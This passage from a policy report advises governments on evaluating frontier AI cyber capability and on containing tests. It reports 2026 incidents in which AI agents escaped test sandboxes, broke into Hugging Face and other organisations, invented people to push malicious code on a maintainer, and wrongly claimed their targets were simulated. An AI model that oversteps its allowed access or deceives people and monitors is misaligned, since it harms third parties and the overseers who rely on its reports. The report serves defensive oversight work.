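- **A disclosed method.** The report should give the tasks, settings, scoring rule and uncertainty.
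- **Independence.** The developer should not have chosen the questions, graded the answers or controlled what the evaluator published.

A finding that a model is dangerous needs fewer of these than a finding that it is safe, because results on capabilities carry over between countries better than results on safeguards.

The UK's AISI, for example, compared open-weight and closed models. In its cyber tests, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Two officials in another country might read this comparison. One runs the cyber-defence agency and wants to know when attackers will have the closed models' cyber abilities on their own computers. The other is considering GLM-5.2 as a homework tutor in Swahili.

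| Condition | Cyber defence | Homework tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Same version | Met, since attackers can download the same weights | Uncertain until the supplier confirms what it runs |
| Same safeguards | Met, since attackers can remove them | Not met, since a cyber score gives no evidence about what the tutor refuses |
| Relevant language and use | Mostly met, though local software may differ | Not met |
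| Disclosed method | The summary omits tasks, budgets and margins, so the official should check the full write-up | The same |
| Independence | Met, since neither company had to approve the test | Met |

The cyber-defence official can use the result for planning, but two models are a small sample. The gap has also been shrinking, so it would be prudent to assume it is four months or less. The UK institute depends on the goodwill of closed-model developers, who compete with these two companies. A similar result from somewhere else would therefore be welcome, although this dependence isn't evidence of bias.

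The education official has learned almost nothing about the tutor and needs a local test.

An official who isn't sure that a supplier's model matches the one in a foreign report can check by rerunning a small part of a benchmark. If the report gives a score of 80% on a large public benchmark, the official's staff can rerun 100 randomly chosen questions with the published settings. The margin of error is about 8 points, so a score of 65% would be good evidence that the model or the set-up is different. A score of 78% would be reassuring, though it wouldn't prove that the safeguards are the same.

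Governments could go further and formally accept foreign tests. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments recognise each other's credible assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent. Microsoft also wants them to require government testing before the most advanced models are released, and to align evaluators' qualifications.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this position, because it sells AI in many countries and would save money if one test counted in all of them. It also wants governments to build on practices already emerging in industry, though governments would still set the requirements and make the final decisions. A government could adopt the rule on equivalence and still insist on the five conditions above.

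### Arguments for and against common methods

Saving time is a fairly strong argument for shared methods. If three governments each required a separate evaluation lasting 20 business days, one after another, a developer would wait about 12 weeks to launch a model. A single test that all three accepted would take four weeks and save the governments staff time.

As Thurnherr argued, common methods also make it harder for developers to seek out the weakest rules. But two countries can run the same test and tolerate different scores. If one blocks models that complete at least 20% of a set of attack tasks and the other allows anything below 60%, a developer still has a reason to prefer the second. Governments that want to prevent this also have to agree on thresholds and penalties, and the Network's points cover neither.

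The main danger of sharing a method is that every country makes the same mistake. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If three countries design their tests independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%, compared with 20% if they share one test. Real tests often draw on the same public data and software, so using three would help less than this. A common test also gives developers more reason to train their models to pass it.

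The Network's eight points create little of this risk, because a Kenyan and a Japanese evaluator can follow all of them and still write completely different tasks. Sharing a set of questions or a judge model creates much more. It therefore seems best to standardise how evaluators report uncertainty, read transcripts and describe their settings, while at least two countries keep their own tasks for testing each serious risk.

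Critics can also object that shared methods reflect the priorities of the countries that write them. The Network has one African member and none from Latin America. The EU's list of risks includes weapons and cyberattacks, which threaten every country, but a government more worried about mobile-money fraud or caste bias would have to add its own tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code could shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide, including in countries that had no part in writing it.

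Companies and governments are competing for influence over the next set of methods. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) calls for common measurements and incident reports, and for the United States to lead. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, favours a system centred on the UN. A smaller country has little chance of leading either effort, but it can write the tests for its own languages and ask for them to be included in the shared methods.

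### Funded work and promises

The UN has mostly created forums and passed resolutions. Zeng and colleagues list one resolution on cooperation in building AI capacity and another that sets the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's assessments could help governments understand the evidence, and the dialogue gives them a place to discuss rules, but neither provides testers or computing power. The secretary-general has also reported on "voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, which are ideas for raising money rather than a budget. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, already offers countries a method for assessing their readiness for AI. A government could use it to identify what it lacks, but someone other than UNESCO would have to pay to fill those gaps.

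The summit in India in February 2026 gave more attention to countries outside the small group with frontier companies. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, connected AI safety in the Global South with inclusion, strong institutions and fair access to computing power and data. These aims don't in themselves give a country the means to hire evaluators. The Network's members planned to meet at the summit to compare lessons and agree on priorities. Their best-practice document followed in July, but UK AISI's account of it refers to the February list of open questions and the Seoul meeting, so how much the summit contributed is unclear.

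Among regional bodies, the EU has gone furthest, with paid evaluation staff and legal powers. The African AI safety institute that Segun and colleagues called for is still a proposal. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but creating it would not by itself provide any tests.

National budgets fund most of the help that a new institute can use immediately, such as the UK's free Engineering Playbook. UK AISI suggests that organisations use the playbook's five layers as a design for their own evaluation platform, or adopt only the parts they need.

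A government offered help building capacity can ask how much money there is, which institution will hold it, how many years it covers and whether it will pay for rerunning tests on new models. If the donor can't answer, the government shouldn't hire staff because of the offer.

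## Measuring what models can do in cyberattacks

The EU's Code, the American voluntary framework and the UK institute's comparison of open-weight models all rely on tests of hacking ability. Evaluators use four main kinds of test, and the more realistic ones cost more.

| Kind of test | What it measures | Cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | What a model knows about security | A few dollars for 1,000 questions | Probably saturated |
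| Short puzzles | One skill at a time, in a small system with a planted flaw | About $10 an attempt | Saturated for most skills |
| Flaws in real software | Finding or exploiting flaws in programs that people use | $10,000 to $50,000 for 100 flaws | Older flaws close to saturated, recent ones not |
| Cyber ranges | Carrying an attack through a whole network | Up to about $430 for a typical run, plus months of work to build the range | The best models solve even a hardened range if nobody defends it |

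The costs for questions and real software are estimates that assume 1,000 tokens per question and five attempts at each flaw, at $20 to $100 per attempt.

### Questions and puzzles

The UK's AISI started with chat-based tests in 2023 and moved on to puzzles and ranges as models improved, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its main cyber reports of 2026 give no scores for knowledge questions alone. A model that solves expert puzzles almost certainly knows the facts behind them, so the questions would add little. Knowledge questions can still screen out a small model that a local company runs on its own machines.

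Security specialists call the short puzzles capture-the-flag challenges, in which the flag is the hidden text. The UK institute has 96 of them and uses 70 to compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the 70 by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen are for someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 are for an apprentice, 19 are for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight are for an expert with more than ten years' experience.

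No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model has since scored 100% in two categories of short challenge (simulated network attacks, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%, respectively. In a third category, evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so evaluators can still learn something from those challenges.

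*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a puzzle cost the UK institute, AISI, about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of 96 puzzles would therefore cost about $4,800. Someone also has to read the transcripts to check for cheating, which AISI found in all its cyber capability evaluations. Even without cheating, solving a puzzle is limited evidence that a model could carry out a real attack. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticises puzzles for being too simple and unrealistic, and for poorly representing the monitoring that an attacker would face.

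### Flaws in real software

Top scores are nearing the maximum on CyberGym, the large set of software flaws that Mougan and colleagues considered the most statistically reliable of three benchmarks. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to the security company TrendAI (2026). TrendAI's own system scored about 97% and produced around 30% of its solutions without using a language model, so a system's rank can depend heavily on the software around the model.

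Evaluators can make such a test useful again by replacing its contents. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the recent ones may be harder. The lower score is more relevant to a government mainly interested in what attackers could do next month.

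Results on unknown flaws conflict. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by an American defence contractor, compares US and Chinese models as attackers. Every model did well on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large production library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes models finding previously unknown flaws in real systems, including a mobile device. A single flaw is too small a sample to show the limits of what models can do. Irregular's discoveries are better evidence that models sometimes succeed, but they don't show how often.

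Testing models on real products takes more staff than testing them on puzzles. Irregular paid from under $1 to nearly $100 per attempt at one of its private challenges, but when a model finds a new flaw in a real product, an expert has to confirm it and report it to the maker.

### The UK institute's range results in 2026

The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the UK institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts that used up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The network was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

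The institute's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure does not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May a newer checkpoint of the same model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six could be chance, because with so few attempts the 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 42 percentage points. The Cooling Tower result is clearer evidence of progress because no model had solved that range before.

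Open-weight models were not far behind. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. By August, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concluded that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish was no longer confined to a few closed models.

#### Zero Energy

The institute later built harder ranges. Its hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The work took five months, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The builders gave the network much stronger protection than The Last Ones had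 and did not deliberately plant a way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

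EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 76% to 100%, so a model that fails one time in five could have produced the same result.

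The testers gave the models only a goal, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. The models did their own security research and built or repaired tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and considers it a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. The models' cyber safeguards were off. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack. The testers had disabled an important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches released since September. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The runs are therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can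 break into one.

The network also differed from most real ones because it was small, had no real users or old systems, and ran entirely on the company's own machines rather than partly in the cloud. It is unclear whether these differences made the attack easier or harder. Because of other limits, the results probably understate the danger, since a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

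OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out its highest cyber rating, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy result support for rating both models Critical. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if "hardened" means something different in each. Zero Energy was less hardened than it could have been, because one protection was disabled and nobody was responding to the attack.

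OpenAI reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher refusal rate makes misuse harder, although about one request in 12 still got through. The Zero Energy result is more relevant to an attacker who steals the model, finds a reliable way past its safeguards, or later gets an open-weight model of similar ability.

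### How the token budget changes a result

An agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or gives a command. When it reaches the tester's token limit, the attempt ends and counts as a failure, even if the agent was close to succeeding. In the Network's 2025 cyber tests, doubling the limit hardly helped. Irregular and the UK's AISI then found that models released since about November 2025 could make good use of limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

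In those tests, each doubling of the budget T added roughly the same number of percentage points, g, to the success rate:

success at T = success at T₀ + g × log₂(T / T₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two figures, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens, and the same gain after that would require 200 million. This pattern can't hold forever, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and some tasks may be beyond the model at any budget.

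A tight token limit lowers scores most on the longest tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. At the 2.5 million limit the institute uses for long-term comparisons, every model would have scored zero, and a government might have concluded that none of them could take over a company network.

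Irregular proposes a measure to help evaluators choose a budget:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of three budgets. At $2 per attempt, one succeeds, so each success costs $40. At $10, six succeed, at about $33 each. At $40, seven succeed, and the cost rises to about $114 each because most of the extra money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. The $10 budget gives the best value and is probably a fair guide to what a criminal would spend. A government worried about hostile states should also test with the $40 budget, since a state might be willing to pay $114 to break into a ministry's systems.

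Evaluators should publish the full curve of success against tokens used, or at least the token limit. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound. AISI's free tool, optstop, can reduce the cost of testing. It keeps running the tasks whose results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

### How fast cyber capability is growing

The UK institute measures growth with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

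growth = 2^(12/d)

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year if it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 3 times |
| UK institute, February 2026 | Cyber, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 6 times |
| UK institute, mid-2026 | Cyber, 2.5 million tokens | 67–91 days | 16–44 times |
| UK institute, mid-2026 | Cyber, 50 million tokens | 40–50 days | 160–560 times |
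| METR, November 2026 | Largely software | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The mid-2026 figures, which The Decoder reported in days, are the latest in the table for cyber tasks. They cover models released over the previous year, while the February estimate went back to late 2024, so part of the acceleration comes from covering a more recent period. Progress across the same year's models also appears about 60% faster when they get a larger budget of 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

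The estimate that growth could reach several hundred times a year is too unreliable to plan around. At 50 million tokens, the best models' horizon was about 14 hours, which is an extrapolation because the longest puzzle in the suite takes a human only 12 hours. Only six puzzles take eight hours or more. Human times are also a rough measure of difficulty for a machine. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 needed less than 11 minutes for a task that might take an expert about 12 hours. The February estimate of the doubling time is more reliable in one respect, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Even at that pace, a government would have less than half a year before the length of tasks models can complete doubled.

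In May, the UK institute compared progress in software and cyber. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's earlier software data, close to its own 4.7 months for cyber. In a more recent estimate for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. An attacker has to understand and write code, so progress in software probably helps with hacking.

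METR's headline figure is still only an indirect guide to what models can do in cyberattacks. Software engineering is a broader skill, and programmers don't usually have to avoid detection or deal with an opponent who changes the system. Progress can also be uneven across skills. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor by 15 points at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but by only one point at evasion. METR's figure is also based on the length of task that a model completes half the time, while the UK institute's uses an 80% success rate. An official could reasonably take METR's figure as a sign that progress has not slowed, but shouldn't use it to predict when a model will be able to break into a particular network.

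### What a country without a range can still measure

Running the hardest tests costs much less than building them. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $2,000, which the hypothetical institute with $300,000 a year could easily afford. If building a similar range took six specialists five months at $8,000 each a month, their salaries alone would cost $240,000. A model might then solve the range on its first attempt, as happened to the UK institute. The hypothetical institute would also need a model with its safeguards off, which developers give to very few governments.

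Harder ranges are likely to need active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes how ranges that never change are becoming easier for attacking agents. Adding defending agents, also built on language models, significantly lowered the attackers' success. Evaluators must also build these defenders and keep them up to date, so the gap between the UK institute and smaller ones will probably grow.

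A country can instead rent a cyber range. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios with hosting included, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Hack The Box sells a range for testing AI systems to customers that include governments. A buyer should ask which developers have used the same scenarios, because a model may have trained on them. Several countries could also share the cost of a custom range, which would suit neighbours whose power companies use similar equipment.

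Cheaper tests such as puzzles can still rank open-weight models, which attackers can run without safeguards, though they can no longer rank the strongest closed models. At the prices the UK institute reported for its range runs, 70 puzzles with five attempts each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens would cost at most about $400 for GLM-5.2 and $10 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute could compare the scores with those of older closed models on the same puzzles.

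Matching results on puzzles may overstate how well an open-weight model can sustain a long attack. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the UK institute's puzzles but only the older Opus 4.5 on its ranges, a difference of about three months of progress. This error is tolerable in a warning system because it makes the warning come early.

Testing stronger models on recent software flaws is probably the best cheap way to evaluate them. A small team could collect 30 flaws that software makers have disclosed and fixed in the last three months. Five attempts at each flaw, at $20 an attempt, would cost $3,000. The score would have a margin of error of as much as 18 percentage points, so the test could distinguish a model that solves 39% of the flaws from one that solves nearly all of them, but it could not rank two similar models. The team would have to replace the flaws several times a year. When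 testing a publicly available closed model, it would also have to count refusals separately.

An institute can learn more from tests that models already pass by recording time and cost. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer one cost about 40% as much to run. As the cost per success falls, more attackers can afford the same attack. Old ranges are also still somewhat useful for testing weaker models, because the number of steps completed can distinguish two models that both fail to finish.

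General knowledge questions and old public puzzles are the best candidates for cutting. Neither tells evaluators much about a leading model now, and models may have seen the old puzzles in training. The money would be better spent on safeguard tests in the country's own languages.

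## Keeping cyber tests contained

In a cyber test, testers give an agent a goal, hacking tools and sometimes days to work, and they often switch off its safeguards. If the agent can reach real computers, it can attack them with the skills the test is meant to measure. In 2026, agents did this in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute.

### The 2026 incidents

*An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July. The company knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model it used. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

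The following week, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models had escaped an internal test and searched for its answers. OpenAI later reported that they had also broken into OpenAI's research systems. No customer data was stolen, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Hugging Face, the victim, detected and contained the agent.

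*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. A partner had built all four tests, and a set-up error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 old transcripts and found three of the cases. The search missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth, from January, which staff found only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as serious.

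The UK institute had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and some reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI found no real-world harm from these incidents, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

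On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun the previous Saturday, so general network monitoring caught it up to three days late.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of 35 runs (3%) was affected. These rates are a poor guide to other tests, because agents reused what others had left behind and some tasks were faulty. But even a much lower rate would matter in a large evaluation. If each run has an independent 1% chance of an unsanctioned action, the chance of at least one in 122 runs is 1 − 0.99¹²², or about 71%.

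### Why instructions are not enough

AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. Fixing the prompts would probably help, but some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

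Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. In September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

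A prompt can even weaken containment. In Anthropic's four cases, the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

The invalid reasoning also complicates monitoring. After its own incident, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning. This may catch an agent that writes about deceiving someone, but a monitor could judge an agent harmless if it mistakenly writes that no real people are involved. It is safer if the monitor also checks which addresses the agent contacts.

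AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This containment makes tests somewhat less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. Testers can restore some of the realism by copying common tools onto the test machine beforehand. They can also log every blocked request, add any harmless tool the agent was missing, and run the task again.

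### What the UK institute changed

The institute's response can serve as a procedure for others:

1. **Stop and investigate.** Staff ended all the runs, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. They reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, and contacted the people and companies affected.
2. **Pause the riskiest tests.** The institute suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made the next three changes.
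3. **Tighten internet access.** Its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, and it began building them into the cyber ranges. Staff now have to justify internet access each time.
4. **Watch runs as they happen.** New monitoring is designed to flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.
5. **Redesign tasks and environments.** Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could damage. They also check that each task is correctly written and that the intended route works.
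6. **Resume in stages.** On 1 October AISI announced that it had finished the first phase, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluation activity.

Some testing was still on hold in October, and the institute described the security work as ongoing. In August it was also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and working out the scope of an independent review by METR.

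The pause lasted about two months and occupied several teams. An institute with eight staff would have to stop nearly everything else to do the same, so it would lose much less time by putting the controls in place before the first test.

Set-up errors will still happen. The one in the Zero Energy range affected only the realism of the test, but a similar error elsewhere could connect an agent to the internet.

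### A minimum checklist

The table combines the UK institute's lessons with advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency. The practical checks in the second column are suggestions. In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the directorate warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) reports that Canada has new federal recommendations on the same problem, which cover restricting agents' access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong.

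| What the institute needs | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A senior official who approves each high-risk test | The official is outside the test team and has the power to refuse |
| A list of ways the agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network | Someone outside the team tries to add to it, and again for each new model |
| No internet access by default | Staff try to reach outside addresses from the agent's machine before every series of runs |
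| Short-lived passwords and keys that open only the test systems | Staff try them elsewhere, and again after they expire |
| A task that the agent can solve within the rules | A person completes it from the agent's starting point |
| Live monitoring by someone who can stop the run | A colleague stages a harmless violation and times the response |
| An emergency shutdown | Staff rehearse it, including with the usual operator away |
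| Logs that the agent cannot alter | Staff reconstruct a trial run from the logs alone |
| A plan for telling victims, the developer and the national cyber agency | Staff call every number on the list |

If an institute can't meet one of these conditions, it should not run an agent with its safeguards off.

Live monitoring is the hardest condition for a small institute to meet. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes about five people working 35 hours each. The Hugging Face intrusion and the UK incident both ran over a weekend, when fewer people are likely to be watching. An institute with eight staff should freeze its test machines whenever nobody is on duty, even though a 15-hour run would then take two or three days.

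Much of what else is needed to contain tests is free. UK AISI has published a sandboxing toolkit and a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. It has also used frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. Staff should therefore remove names, internal addresses and old project files from the test machine, because an agent could use them to target colleagues.

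### Where to run the tests

A new institute can build a secure facility, use a partner's, or run only tests that need no live network. These tests include puzzles and recent software flaws that an agent can work on inside one isolated machine. The costs below are rough estimates for the hypothetical institute with $300,000 a year for testing.

| Choice | Cost | Safety | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
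| Own secure facility | $335,000 a year, plus $240,000 to build a range | Depends on a team with no experience of containing agents | The institute decides what to test and when, though closed models still need the developer's consent |
| Time in a partner's facility | About $20,000 per visit, if the partner charges nothing | Experienced staff and tested controls, but mistakes are still possible | The partner sets the dates and decides what data can leave |
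| No live network | About $15,000 a year | Safest, as long as the isolation works | The institute controls the tests, but can't measure an attack across a whole network |

The first estimate assumes two security engineers at $80,000 each and an eight-GPU server at $175,000 a year. The second covers travel for two people for a month and about a dozen range runs. The third covers four rounds of recent software flaws at $3,000 each, with some money left for puzzles.

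Isolation is simplest with an open-weight model, because the institute can run both the model and the test on computers with no outside connection. Testing a closed model requires a connection to its developer's servers. The institute can put that connection on a separate machine that only passes text to and from the model. The machine that runs the agent's commands then needs no outside connection.

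Most new institutes should start without a live network. When a decision depends on how a model handles a whole network, the institute can ask for time in a partner's facility. Building its own facility makes sense mainly when the institute needs to test models on equipment that no partner simulates.

Before a visit, the two institutes should agree in writing who can stop a run, who would notify victims and who would pay for any damage. The visitors should also ask to see the partner's emergency shutdown work. Even the UK institute, which is among the most experienced in the world, had inadequate controls in July.

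### The European inquiries

The European Commission is considering whether OpenAI and Anthropic broke the AI Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's access to three outside organisations. The report doesn't list the UK institute's test as a subject of the requests.

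The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisation (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. The Commission can fine companies if it finds a violation.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contested the Act's reach in October because the agents were being tested when they attacked. Stanciuc, however, reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

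The companies' best argument is that they intended to run laboratory tests, and that an accident doesn't turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. This is plausible for an unreleased model, but the exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market when the test ran.

A broad exemption would leave a serious gap, since developers run some of their most dangerous tests before release and with safeguards off. A very narrow exemption might discourage them from testing thoroughly or lead them to test outside the EU. The Commission could avoid both problems by letting developers choose their tests while holding them responsible for containment.

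A national institute should get legal advice before its first high-risk test, whatever the Commission decides. An exemption from the AI Act would not protect the institute from computer-crime laws if its agent broke into a company's server, and the company might be in another country.

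## Keeping defences in step with AI cyber capability

A test result protects nobody until someone changes a real network. On 22 June 2026, six senior cyber officials from the Five Eyes countries told executives what to change. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) expects frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and warns: "The timeline is not years, it is months." It asks organisations to do five things:

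1. Disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer get updates.
4. Limit who can use critical systems, and check their identity properly.
5. Rehearse for break-ins, assuming that some will succeed.

The agencies acknowledge that their advice is not new. They set no thresholds or deadlines, which is understandable in a statement for every organisation in five countries. But this means a company that plans to replace its old systems in 2032 could claim to be following the advice. A government that wants more than general advice has to decide in advance which test result triggers which action, who acts and by when.

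### Setting triggers before the result arrives

Developers already tie some decisions to test results. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. The company plans as though each new model could reach that level. When OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", it initially limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

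Those triggers control what a company releases, but a government needs its own triggers for the networks it runs or regulates. The actions and deadlines in the table below are suggestions for an invented country, but the dates in the last column are real.

| Result | Action | Who acts | Deadline | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model takes over a weakly defended network | Patch internet-facing systems within 7 days instead of 30 | Head of the cyber-defence agency | 2 weeks | April 2026 |
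| An open-weight model does the same | Isolate every system that no longer gets updates | The top official in each ministry | 60 days | Probably by August 2026 |
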